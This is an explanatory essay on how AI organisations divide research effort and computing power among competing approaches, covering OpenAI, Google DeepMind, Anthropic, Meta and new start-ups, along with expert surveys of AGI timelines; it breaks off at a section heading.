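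An organisation can explore too much. If it keeps starting new projects, it may never get good enough at any of them to benefit. Goldstone et al. (2023) reached a similar conclusion about how beliefs spread through a community, where an intermediate amount of exploration worked best.

### What if the approaches fail together?

How much dividing effort helps depends heavily on how the approaches' chances of success are related. Kitcher assumes, to simplify the algebra, that two methods can't both succeed, while the original example with ten researchers assumes that the methods' chances are independent. In AI, a single obstacle could cause several approaches to fail.

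The table shows the best division of the ten researchers under each assumption. In every row, each method on its own has the same chance of success as before, and putting everyone on A gives a 58.1% chance of success.

| How the methods are related | Best division | Chance that at least one works |
|---|---|---|
| They cannot both succeed | 6 on A, 4 on B | 75.0% |
| They are independent | 7 on A, 3 on B | 63.5% |
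| There is a 30% chance of an obstacle that defeats both | 8 on A, 2 on B | 59.2% |

If the approaches share an obstacle, dividing the researchers among them adds only about one percentage point. Many alternatives to larger LLMs may share one, because they are also neural networks, run on the same kinds of chips and use similar training methods. A company with ten projects may therefore have fewer than ten independent chances of success. For example, if Sutskever is right that today's networks generalise badly, a world model built from the same kind of network may have the same weakness.

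Related approaches do have one advantage, since a result from one is evidence about the others. Weitzman thought it plausible that, other things being equal, Pandora should start with a box whose contents are closely related to those of other boxes. An experiment that showed why neural networks need so many examples would help people judge both LLMs and world models.

AI systems also often combine approaches that these models treat as rivals. AlphaEvolve needed an LLM to make suggestions and a conventional program to score them. Work on an approach that never succeeds by itself may still supply part of a successful system.

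### When a fair test costs billions

A company can't divide a very large training run between two approaches as easily as ten researchers can split seven and three, because two runs with half the computing power don't show what one full-sized run would have shown. This is Kitcher's critical-mass problem with computers instead of people. In *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, Scherer (2011) found that, in a case where a few outcomes are worth far more than the rest, the best number of trials falls as each one gets more expensive.

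Nelson's solution would be to test many ideas cheaply and run only the best at full scale. This works if small experiments predict the results of large ones. Suppose two methods have these errors, where C is the amount of computing power relative to a small test:

method X: error = 2 × C^(−0.10)

method Y: error = 3 × C^(−0.15)

In the small test, Y's error is 50% higher than X's, and a company might drop it. But Y improves faster as computing power grows, and overtakes X once both have about 3,300 times as much. A company that also tested both methods with 100 times the original computing power would have seen the gap shrink to 19%, and could have noticed, without paying for a full-sized run, that Y was catching up.

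Real results may not follow smooth curves, and some abilities might appear only in large systems. The argument between Sutskever and Patel about whether new ideas need the largest computers depends largely on this. If trends in small experiments are reliable, a company can explore many approaches for a small part of its budget. If they aren't, each serious alternative may need its own very large budget, and few organisations can pay for more than one or two.

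### When nobody can tell what a result means

Kitcher assumes that everybody will recognise a correct answer, and Weitzman assumes that opening a box reveals what is inside. An AI experiment often leaves more doubt, because a good idea can fail when the code has a bug or the computer is too small.

Suppose a new method has a 20% chance of being good, and a test would miss a good method half the time. If the method fails the test, it still has an 11% chance of being good. It may then deserve a smaller budget, but not necessarily none. Its supporters will be more convincing if they said before the test which result would make them give up.

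Researchers also have to estimate each method's chance of success. Kitcher admits that nobody knows these chances exactly, but thinks a rough sense that a method has too many or too few people may be enough. The study by Wen and colleagues gives some reason to doubt this, since their experts picked the better of two ideas no more often than if they had guessed.

A rough division can work well even when the estimates are wrong. Suppose seven of the ten researchers work on A and three on B, but both methods have a limit of 45%. Their chance of success is 58%, close to the best possible 60%. If they had all chosen one method, it would be 44%. Doubt about which approach is better is therefore a reason to divide the effort.

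### How a race changes the choice

Competition between companies won't necessarily produce a good division of effort. Suppose two companies must each choose one approach. A has a 60% chance of working and B has a 30% chance, and the companies' own efforts make no difference to these odds. If both choose A, each has a 30% chance of being first. A company that switched to B would have only a 21% chance, so neither switches. The chance that at least one company's approach works is therefore 60%, when it would be 72% if they chose different approaches.

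With three companies on A, each has a 20% chance, and switching becomes slightly better. More competitors can therefore lead to more variety, but also to waste. *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research* describes a model in which some duplication is useful because it makes success more likely, but competing firms may duplicate each other's work too much. Firms also often know about the same options because many possible ways to attack a problem are public, as *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* observes.

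A race also leaves less time to recover from a failed bet. Weitzman expected a firm deadline to favour safer projects, for much the same reason that Pandora should choose A if she can open only one box. A laboratory head who expects a competitor to build AGI within three years has little reason to pursue an approach that needs ten. People who expect AGI soon may therefore put nearly all their resources into LLMs even if they think another approach would be better in the long run. Their decision is weak evidence about which approach is best.

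Public funders and foundations don't have to outcompete companies, so they can support approaches that companies neglect. Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, argues that a good division of researchers depends on institutions as well as on individuals following their own interests. A funder still has to consider critical mass. If a neglected approach needs 30 people and a large computer for a fair test, ten small grants to ten approaches may produce ten failures that nobody can interpret. The funder would probably learn more by choosing one or two approaches and funding them fully.

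## How do AI organisations choose among competing bets?

In most AI companies, a few research leaders decide which projects get large amounts of computing power. Other researchers try to persuade them with early results, and some of those who fail leave and start their own companies. Companies publish very little about how they divide their computing power, so outsiders rely on interviews, leaks and the documents companies file before going public.

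### How OpenAI ranks its projects

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, runs its research jointly with the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. In the interview *OpenAI’s Research Playbook* (2026), Chen said one group works on pre-training, another on reinforcement learning, and another on alignment and the later stages of training. Each tries to scale up its main method and also looks for new ones. Chen said the overall plan should stay stable, while the order of the work and the resources for each part can change.

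OpenAI's leaders have to reconsider their priorities whenever they allocate computing power. Chen's interviewer had heard that they go through about 300 projects every one or two months, a figure Chen neither confirmed nor corrected. He said OpenAI gives large blocks of computing power to perhaps three to five bets in each group. If the three groups he listed are the only ones, that makes 9 to 15 main bets. Managers also get a flexible pool, which they can use to support ideas they believe in or adjust the allocations from above. OpenAI has recently been concentrating on fewer bets and giving managers more direction on where to use computing power.

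Researchers lower down can change the plan if they bring what Chen called "cold hard evidence". They normally get this evidence from small experiments, then ask for enough computing power to try the idea on a larger model. But even small experiments need computing power, which not everyone can get. Researchers have to apply to top executives for computing "credits", according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026), a Financial Times report based partly on interviews with ten current and former employees. People close to the company said executives often refused requests from researchers who didn't work on LLMs, or gave them too little to test their ideas properly. A sympathetic manager with a flexible pool of computing power could solve this problem, but a researcher whose manager also doubts the idea may never get the evidence needed to change anyone's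 mind.

Leaders' support can also keep work on an unpopular idea going. Before OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, its existing training methods were working so well that some staff asked why they should try anything else. Chen credits Pachocki, Ilya Sutskever and others with the conviction to continue, and says it took a lot of steering to get the whole company behind the work. But this idea succeeded, and Chen didn't say how many other ideas with equally determined supporters failed.

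How managers judge people could make minority research directions harder to sustain. Chen said that good research managers develop an intuition for who will do well, partly by asking whether they would have had the same ideas as that person. He also values people who propose projects that sound almost too crazy. Still, a manager who looks for intuitions like their own will tend to promote people who agree with them. In March's simulation, organisations learned less when everyone adopted the official beliefs quickly.

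### When does a project end?

Chen and Pachocki haven't publicly described a fixed rule for stopping a project. In an earlier interview, *From Vibe Coding to Vibe Researching* (2025), they said researchers should persist with important problems but be honest with themselves about whether an idea is working, and they warned against setting out to prove that it works. They also said a bug can stay in the software for months and invalidate every experiment, which makes it hard to know whether the idea itself has failed.

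Some OpenAI projects ended because the company wanted their resources for something else. Christopher reports in *What ChatGPT maker OpenAI’s IPO plans mean for the future* that OpenAI shut down or delayed several initiatives in 2026 and concentrated on making its coding agent, Codex, more widely available. Greg Brockman gave a similar reason for abandoning video generation. Outsiders can learn little from such closures about whether the research was promising.

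Jerry Tworek's departure from OpenAI, where he led work on reasoning, shows how a scientific disagreement can become a dispute over resources. Tworek wanted to work on continual learning. People familiar with the dispute said Pachocki disagreed with his particular approach and thought OpenAI's existing LLM architecture was more promising. People close to Tworek told the Financial Times that he asked for more staff and computing power and the leadership refused, which led to a stand-off with Pachocki. Tworek left in January 2026 after about seven years.

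Tworek and Pachocki had both backed reasoning models before most of the company did, so their earlier success did little to help colleagues decide which of them was right this time.

Tworek thinks the problem goes beyond OpenAI. In an interview described in The Decoder's *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled*, he said all the major AI companies are improving the same transformer technology and selling products that most users can't tell apart. He blamed competition, rigid divisions between teams and very high pay, which makes people reluctant to risk their jobs on an idea that will probably fail.

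Chen denied that OpenAI had neglected long-term work. He told the Financial Times that "long-term, foundational research", including hundreds of projects that began with individual researchers, still accounts for most of its computing power and investment. Chen and his critics could both be right, because a five-year project to improve how LLMs reason is long-term research but doesn't help somebody who wants to replace LLMs.

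Some people left OpenAI at around the same time for reasons other than technical approach. The economist Tom Cunningham suggested that his team was moving from impartial research towards work that promoted the company. Andrea Vallone, who led research on how models should behave, had the job of protecting users who were becoming emotionally attached to ChatGPT, which two people familiar with her departure described as an "impossible" mission.

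### How much computing power goes to experiments?

A company uses computing power for many experiments before it trains the model it will release. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated the size of the two parts for OpenAI in 2024:

final training runs / all research and development computing ≈ $0.48 billion / $5 billion = 9.6%

The remaining 90% or so paid for experiments, artificial training data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released.

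Epoch AI started with press reports of documents OpenAI had shown investors in September 2024, so the figures for the last part of the year were projections. The figures included $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, but the accountants had spread the research costs over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which implies that OpenAI committed $2 billion to research computing in 2024. If the period was three years, the total for training and research would be $6 billion, and the share for final training runs would fall to 8%.

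The cost of the final runs is even less certain. OpenAI hasn't published the cost of training GPT-4.5, probably the most expensive model it released in the period. Epoch AI estimated that the run used 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. These ranges imply a cost between $130 million and $1.19 billion. Both extremes are unlikely, but even $1.19 billion would be only 24% of the $5 billion. The conclusion that most of the money went to other work is therefore much more certain than the 9.6% figure.

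Two Chinese companies provided a useful comparison when they sold shares to the public in January 2026. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, combined the companies' accounts with estimates of what it cost to train their models:

| Company | Research and development computing | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
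| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |

A company that is behind could save on experiments by copying what the leaders have found to work. MiniMax's higher share fits this idea, but Z.ai's share does not, and three companies are too few to establish a pattern. MiniMax's share also depends heavily on the estimated cost of one video model, and falls to about 12% if that model is left out of the training costs.

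These are shares of spending. Experiments probably account for a smaller share of the calculations performed, because chips sit idle more often during experiments while researchers find bugs and restart failed jobs.

All of the 90% that OpenAI devotes to experiments could go to LLMs. For example, researchers might try 50 mixtures of training text to find the best one. The figure therefore doesn't measure the share OpenAI gives to competing approaches.

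### The promise to Superalignment

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to look for ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI said it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the problem over the next four years.

The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team soon afterwards, according to an MIT Technology Review excerpt on OODA Loop. Leike said publicly that his group had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken second place to products. Fortune reported the same month, citing people familiar with the team, that it never received close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests. OpenAI said it was spreading the team's work across its research groups.

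Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, estimated that nearly half of the company's staff working on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left by August 2024 (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI continued to do alignment research, but that research no longer had its own team leaders to argue for its share of resources.

The promise would have been weaker than it sounded even if OpenAI had kept it, because it covered 20% of a fixed amount of computing power while the company kept buying more. If OpenAI had spread the 20% evenly over four years, the team would have received 5% of the July 2023 amount each year. If the company's total supply had then tripled every year, the team's share would have fallen from 5% in the first year to less than 0.2% in the fourth. OpenAI could also have held back most of the computing power until the final year. Such a promise would protect a research direction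 better if it guaranteed a share of each year's total and someone outside management could check that it was kept.

### Google DeepMind and the cost of two laboratories

Google had two rival AI laboratories for almost a decade. Researchers at Google Brain helped invent the transformer, while DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014, was best known for reinforcement learning and game-playing systems such as AlphaGo. Both labs were training large language models by the early 2020s. In April 2023, a few months after ChatGPT became popular, Google merged them into Google DeepMind under Demis Hassabis.

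Jeff Dean, who had led Google's AI research, later said he had written a one-page memo arguing that Google was foolish to split its people and computing power among separate language-model projects. Google was paying for duplicate work at Google Brain and DeepMind, and neither had produced a frontier model. But the two laboratories had different leaders, hiring and ideas about what mattered. Until they merged, a researcher who couldn't get support from one could try the other without leaving Google.

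Hassabis has tried to keep some variety in the merged laboratory's work. He said in December 2025 that about half of its effort goes into scaling and half into innovation, because he expects AGI to need both. Few research leaders have publicly given numbers for how their laboratory divides its work, but Hassabis didn't say whether "effort" meant people, money or computing power. It also isn't clear whether a project such as AlphaEvolve counts as scaling or innovation. Hassabis has since handed the daily running of the laboratory to Koray Kavukcuoglu, and Google hasn't said whether the division still applies.

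Google can afford to explore more research directions than a start-up because its other businesses make a great deal of money. It can pay for years of work on world models or protein structures without revenue from a chatbot. That protection depends on what the company's leaders want, and researchers at Meta lost similar protection when their leaders' priorities changed.

### Anthropic's case for concentration

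Anthropic has made a more concentrated bet on using Claude to automate its own research, and then using the improved models to automate more of it. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by thezvi, describes this as the company's core business plan. In the S-1, which Anthropic had to file before selling shares to the public, the company claims that it will lose to its rivals if this plan doesn't succeed.

There are good arguments for Anthropic's plan to concentrate on coding. A company with less computing power than its largest competitors may not have enough for several serious attempts. Coding is a convenient choice because customers pay for it, computers can check much of the result, and better coding tools help Anthropic's own researchers. If automated research works, the company could explore other approaches later at a much lower cost.

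Tworek, who complains that AI companies are too alike, still praised Anthropic for its focus and execution with a smaller team and less computing power than OpenAI. Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. This is strong evidence that focus works as a business strategy, but much weaker evidence about whether it will produce AGI, because customers pay for what Claude can do now.

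The main weakness of the plan is that automated researchers may explore less widely than people do. The AI agents in Zhong and colleagues' study rarely proposed the approaches that human researchers later chose. Chen at OpenAI is making a bet similar to Anthropic's. He said there were probably few big new ideas left to try before models can do sustained research themselves, and that they would reach that point soon. If he is wrong about the timing, both companies will have given up years of exploration.

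Anthropic's filing also gives unusual detail on how the company uses its computing power. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. At most 27% of this went to serving customers, and at least 66% went to training, research and the company's own use of Claude. A year earlier, serving customers accounted for at most 44%. Tom's Hardware calculated some of these figures from the accounts, and notes that Anthropic doesn't disclose how it decides the split. The filing also doesn't separate experiments from final training runs, or LLM research from anything else.

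Anthropic's long contracts for computing power could make it harder to change direction. Forlini (2026) puts the commitments at up to $567 billion, while Tom's Hardware and thezvi both put them at roughly $800 billion, presumably because they count different contracts. Anthropic has to pay for much of this computing power whether or not it uses it. The chips could run many kinds of neural network, so the hardware doesn't tie the company to LLMs. But Anthropic will need enormous revenue to pay for the contracts, and its current products are LLMs.

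### Why LeCun left Meta

Meta, then called Facebook, founded its research group FAIR in 2013 under Yann LeCun. FAIR published most of its work, and its researchers had considerable freedom to choose their projects. After ChatGPT's release, Meta set up a separate group to build generative AI products. Meta's Llama models became popular because anyone could download them, but Llama 4 disappointed many developers in April 2025, and Mark Zuckerberg decided to start again.

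He created Meta Superintelligence Labs that June. He hired Alexandr Wang, the head of the data company Scale AI, to lead it as part of a deal in which Meta paid about $14 billion for 49% of Scale. FAIR became part of the new organisation. In October Meta cut about 600 jobs there, including some at FAIR, but spared the new group building its largest models.

LeCun announced in November 2025 that he would leave to start a company. He said he wanted to build systems that understand the physical world, remember, reason and plan. In later interviews he described LLMs as a dead end for superintelligence, and said people at Meta would have preferred him not to say so in public. He also complained that Wang had little research experience, and thought closing FAIR's robotics group had been a mistake.

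LeCun also had a commercial reason to leave Meta. World models might be most useful in factories, vehicles and hospitals, which are not Meta's main business. LeCun said he told Zuckerberg he could do the work faster and more cheaply outside Meta, because other companies would share the cost, and that Zuckerberg agreed to work with him. The separation was therefore friendlier than some coverage suggested.

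Meta had a reasonable case too. Wang told staff that smaller teams would need fewer conversations to make a decision and would give each person more responsibility. Meta had funded LeCun's research for 12 years, and that research had produced V-JEPA 2 only months earlier. The company's language models were falling behind, and it needed better ones whether or not LeCun was right about what comes later. It had the money to keep a large world-model group as well, but a chief scientist who openly doubts the company's main project makes it harder to recruit people for that project.

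### When a disagreement becomes a company

A researcher who loses an argument inside a company can sometimes take the idea elsewhere. The field then pursues both directions, even though neither company wanted to pay for both. Three new companies show how much money is now available for this:

| Company | Founder and former employer | Aim | Money raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMI Labs | Yann LeCun, Meta | World models that predict abstractions | $1.03 billion, announced in March 2026 |
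| Safe Superintelligence | Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI | A safe superintelligence, based on an undisclosed principle of learning | About $3 billion by November 2025, and $5 billion from Nvidia in July 2026 |
| Ineffable Intelligence | David Silver, Google DeepMind | A system that learns from its own experience without human data | About $1.1 billion, announced in April 2026 |

These are huge sums for companies with little or nothing to sell. Alexandre LeBrun, who runs AMI Labs, has said it could take years to turn the research into commercial products.

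These investments are still small compared with spending on LLMs. OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 and had revenue of $13 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*). Research and development accounted for $19 billion of that spending, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Financials Leaked Ahead Of IPO*. At that rate, OpenAI's research and development spending matches AMI Labs' first funding round about every 20 days. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing power in 2026. The investments in the table total roughly $10 billion, which would cover about ten weeks of that.

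Sutskever told Patel in 2025 that such comparisons exaggerate the difference, because large companies use much of their computing power to serve customers and put much of their research into product features. This was a fair point, but Anthropic's accounts weaken it. Over six months, the company had at least $5.9 billion worth of computing left after serving customers, which it could use for training, research and its own needs. That is more than AMI Labs and Ineffable Intelligence have raised together.

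The founder's funding is better compared with what they could have got by staying. A projection cited by Epoch AI put OpenAI's spending on research and development computing at about $9 billion in 2025. Divided equally among 300 projects, that would be $30 million each. The real division is very unequal, and projects outside the main bets probably get much less. A billion dollars from investors could therefore be a large increase for someone whose direction is unpopular with the leadership.

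Leaving to start a company protects famous researchers' unpopular ideas much better than other researchers' unpopular ideas. Investors can't easily judge an untested theory of learning, so they probably rely on the reputation of the person proposing it. LeCun shared the Turing Award, computing's most famous prize, Sutskever co-founded OpenAI, and Silver led the work on AlphaGo. A PhD student with an equally good idea is unlikely to raise a billion dollars.

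When dissenters leave, the company they leave also changes. Meta lost its best-known critic of LLMs when LeCun left, and his former colleagues are now less likely to hear the case for world models at work. If enough dissenters leave, views on research may become more uniform within each company even as they become more varied across the field.

A new company doesn't always pursue a new direction. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, partly to put more emphasis on safety, but it now competes with OpenAI using broadly the same methods. Investors eventually want revenue, and the easiest way for an AI company to earn it in 2026 is to sell an LLM. Safe Superintelligence may face the same pressure if its first product is a language model, as press reports have suggested.

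### What public funders can add

Governments can't match these budgets, but they can pay for several competing ideas at once. ARPA did this with speech recognition in the 1970s, and the simplest system in its programme was the closest to the method that later became dominant.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has a programme worth more than £40 million, called Scaling Compute, that aims to cut the cost of the hardware for training large AI models to less than a thousandth of what it is now. The agency deliberately chose teams that disagree about how to do this. One company does the calculations inside the memory, so that the chip doesn't have to keep moving numbers back and forth. Another is trying to use the random noise in electronic circuits that ordinary chips have to suppress.

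The programme addresses Hooker's worry that today's chips favour today's methods. If one of the designs works, researchers might be able to test ideas that run badly on graphics processors. But several teams must share the £40 million, which is within the range Hooker gives for developing a single new chip, so the agency can pay for prototypes but not finished products. It will depend on private investors to develop a successful design further.

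### Has AI research become narrower?

*A Narrowing of AI Research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2020) is the best-known attempt to measure how varied AI research is. It uses the text of papers on a large preprint website to sort the research into topics, then tracks the variety of topics over time.

A simple measure of variety is the chance that two papers picked at random are about different topics:

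variety = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + …)

Each p is one topic's share of the papers. With four topics of equal size, the result is 0.75. If one topic has 85% of the papers and the other three have 5% each, it is 0.27. More elaborate measures also account for how different the topics are.

Klinger and colleagues found that the variety of AI research had stopped growing in the years before their study, even as the number of papers rose quickly. This is closer to stagnation than to the collapse that people sometimes cite the paper for. Research involving companies was less varied than university research, had more influence, and specialised in deep learning methods that need a lot of data and computing power. The study describes the field before ChatGPT.

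Industry has gained much more control over the resources needed for large experiments. *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) reports that companies built 11% of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96% in 2021. About 21% of new AI PhDs in North America went into industry in 2004, compared with about 70% in 2020. The choices of a few companies therefore matter much more now, though this doesn't prove that research has narrowed, because companies could in principle explore many directions.

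Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined about 41 million papers in other sciences and found that scientists who used AI published more and received more citations, but collectively covered a range of topics nearly 5% smaller. AI tools work best where there is already plenty of data, which may draw scientists towards established subjects. AI research could narrow in the same way if automated researchers prefer problems with a clear score, though nobody has yet measured this.

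Counting topics can miss a narrowing of research directions. Papers on using LLMs in medicine and in law would count as two topics, but they depend on the same research direction. Published papers also leave out most of what happens inside frontier laboratories. The reports from OpenAI are evidence that at least one of these laboratories has narrowed its research, since it has closed projects unrelated to language models. The funding for AMI Labs and Ineffable Intelligence is evidence of broadening elsewhere, but this evidence doesn't show whether the field as a whole has narrowed.

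### Which arrangements protect minority directions?

A separate organisation with its own money gives a research bet the strongest protection, because no rival project can take its computing power when a competitor releases a better chatbot. Such a shift can happen quickly, as when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" over ChatGPT in December 2025 in response to Google's Gemini 3. A separate organisation still has to satisfy its investors, and it may lack the computing power to test an idea at full scale.

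Inside a company, flexible pools like the ones Chen describes are probably the most useful arrangement for a new idea, because they let one manager support something the leadership doubts. They work less well once the idea needs a large training run, which the leaders have to agree to. A fixed share for a whole direction could help at that stage, but Superalignment's experience suggests that a public promise is not enough. The team needed a clear yearly amount and somebody with the power to enforce it.

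Keeping rival laboratories under one owner also protects variety in research, but it duplicates work. Google's decision to merge Google Brain and DeepMind was sensible for catching up with OpenAI, but it could still set the company back if the merged laboratory's leaders dislike the next important idea.

These arrangements are hard to compare because no frontier laboratory publishes how much computing power it gives to each research direction. OpenAI could settle much of the dispute between Chen and his former colleagues by reporting what share goes to work that doesn't depend on LLMs, and how many requests for such work it refuses. Even two-year-old figures would help, and they would reveal little to competitors. The best source so far has been the documents that companies file when they sell shares, but investors mainly want to know what the computing power costs and how much revenue it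 brings in, and have less reason to ask which ideas received none.

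## What does the disagreement do to forecasts of AI timelines?

People who disagree about which approach will work usually also disagree about timelines. Forecasts published in 2026 put the most advanced AI milestones anywhere from 2027 to 2098. The dispute over whether current methods are enough explains part of this range, and the wording of the forecasting questions explains a surprising amount of the rest. Many forecasters also rely on the same evidence, so their agreement is weaker support for a forecast than if they had reached it independently.

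### How a dispute over approach moves the date

Suppose two forecasters, Clara and David, agree that AGI has a 20% chance of arriving each year if current methods are enough, and a 3% chance each year if it needs a new idea. Clara thinks there is an 80% chance that current methods are enough, while David puts it at 20%. The probability that AGI still hasn't arrived after t years is then:

Clara: 0.8 × 0.80^t + 0.2 × 0.97^t

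David: 0.2 × 0.80^t + 0.8 × 0.97^t

Clara's figure falls to 50% after about 4 years and David's after about 16, so their median dates are about 12 years apart even though they disagree about only one thing.

Waiting won't settle the matter quickly. Even if current methods are enough, there is a 33% chance that AGI will take more than five years. If it needs a new idea, the chance is 86%. After five years without AGI, Clara's confidence in current methods becomes:

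(0.8 × 0.328) / (0.8 × 0.328 + 0.2 × 0.859) ≈ 60%

David's confidence falls from 20% to 9%. Clara's median is now about 6 years away and David's is about 20. They disagree slightly less about whether current methods are enough, but their dates are further apart. To agree sooner, they would need evidence about the methods, such as how much better larger models do on unfamiliar problems.

### Does needing a new idea mean a long wait?

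David's late date depends on both the figure of 3% a year and his doubts about current methods. *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that needing a new idea doesn't necessarily make AGI far away.

Alexander uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it has lasted so far. If the last breakthrough of a certain size came a years ago, then:

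chance of the next one within t years = t / (a + t)

By Alexander's count, the transformer is nine years old and modern deep learning is sixteen. An idea as important as the transformer therefore has a 50% chance of arriving within nine years and a 25% chance within three. For an idea as important as deep learning, the figures are sixteen years and about five.

If David used Alexander's formula and the new idea led to AGI at once, his median would fall from 16 years to about 7 with the nine-year figure, or to about 11 with the sixteen-year figure.

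Alexander also expects companies to adopt a new idea quickly. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, but developers spent most of that time building larger models, and companies already have the computers. He thinks that if scaling stopped working, they would spend a few months trying existing proposals and then progress at the old rate.

One reply is that the formula also leaves a 25% chance that the next transformer-sized idea will take more than 27 years. Alexander thinks the growing number of researchers will make the wait shorter than that, but AGI might need two or three new ideas, one after another. The result also depends on which breakthrough he counts from. Counting from the reasoning methods of 2024 would give a median wait of two years, and counting from the multi-layer perceptron, which he dates to 1967, would give 59.

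A new approach might also run badly on chips designed for today's networks, or need to learn from slow real-world experience. Existing computers would then help much less than Alexander expects. Sarma and colleagues raise the further possibility that current systems can't invent the designs that would replace them. In that case, automating AI research with LLMs wouldn't bring the new approach any sooner.

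Alexander's argument is a good reply to anyone who concludes directly from "LLMs aren't enough" that "AGI is decades away", but it is a poor way to estimate when AGI will arrive. His own forecast, in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, is very wide. He defines AGI as AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045.

Some researchers seem to think a new idea could come soon. The publication Cybernews polled 103 researchers in October 2026, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. About 52% said AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, and 66% said AGI already existed or would arrive within five years, so at least 18% gave both answers. The poll was small, and those who believe AGI already exists may have understood the question about breakthroughs differently.

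### What did the surveys ask?

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed people who publish in leading AI conferences and journals. It asks some of them when they expect high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which covers every task, and others when they expect all occupations to be "fully automatable".

| Survey | Researchers | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance that all occupations are automatable |
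|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | late 2130s |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reported the 2023 results. The version later published in a journal also gives the dates for a 10% chance, 2027 for HLMI and 2037 for all occupations. Someone who saw only "2047" would miss that the survey respondents also gave a 10% chance of HLMI within just over three years.

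The latest results are in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024 but published them only in September 2026, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio. The answers therefore don't reflect events in 2025 or 2026.

The most puzzling result is the gap between the two columns of dates. Occupations are made up of tasks, so all of them should be automatable by the time HLMI arrives and machines can do every task. But researchers in the latest survey expect this to happen 56 years after HLMI arrives. Sarma and colleagues say that full automation also requires economic deployment, but the survey asked when occupations would be "automatable", meaning that machines could do them, whether or not anyone used the machines.

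Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large. The order of the questions may partly explain it. People who answered the question about all occupations had first considered particular jobs, including one they expected to be among the last automated. Thinking about a hard case such as a priest or a judge could easily make automating all occupations seem slower. Different people answered the two questions, so no respondent had to reconcile the conflicting answers.

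Smaller changes in wording can also move the result by 10 to 15 years, even when the definition stays the same, according to Sarma and colleagues. For example, AI Impacts asks some people for the year in which the probability will reach 50%, and others for the probability by a given year. The second version tends to produce later dates.

The trend towards earlier dates is more reliable than any single date, because AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) used almost the same questions as the earlier rounds. But we can't tell from the trend which wording of the questions gives the right date.

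The published dates also depend on how AI Impacts combines the answers. It fits a curve to each person's answers and averages the curves, so "2047" is the year in which the average probability reaches 50%. In the 2016 survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, the median respondent put full automation of labour 100 years away, while the averaged curves gave about 120 years.

### Who didn't answer?

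For the latest survey, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 researchers and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%. It then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580.

A low response rate biases a survey only if people's opinions affect whether they reply. Suppose a quarter of researchers expect HLMI within ten years, and 15% of them reply, compared with 8% of everyone else. The overall response rate will be about 10%, and the people who expect HLMI soon will make up 38% of the sample instead of 25%. Grace and her colleagues found in 2023 that most of the groups they could compare had replied at similar rates, but nobody knows the opinions of the people who didn't reply.

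A different gap in the sample could make the forecast dates too late. Portfolio reports that researchers at frontier laboratories are probably under-represented, because their employers now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds researchers to survey. In interviews by Field and colleagues, laboratory staff were less sceptical than academics about rapid progress.

In the spring of 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its smaller panel about a demanding form of AGI, one that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such AGI existed. Assuming they do, the median forecast was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

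People often quote 2050 without its condition. An expert who gave both median answers would give AGI only a 40% chance of arriving by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), so their unconditional median would be later.

Superforecasters gave an earlier date than experts on a near-term question about when AI will succeed on 80% of software tasks that take a person eight hours or more. Their median was 2028, while the experts' was 2030 and the public's was 2037.

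The panel's medians also hide large disagreements. On the question about a Millennium Prize Problem, for example, a quarter of the experts gave a probability of at least 81% and another quarter gave at most 30%, according to Sarma and colleagues.

The institute asked its panel to predict what share of the panel's own members would say in 2030 that progress had been "rapid", and the average answer was 23%. The institute's report first presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, which changed its meaning. An expert might answer 23% because she expects moderate progress that about a quarter of her colleagues will call rapid. The institute corrected the wording after the blogger titotal and others criticised it, according to an update to *Introducing LEAP*.

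### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

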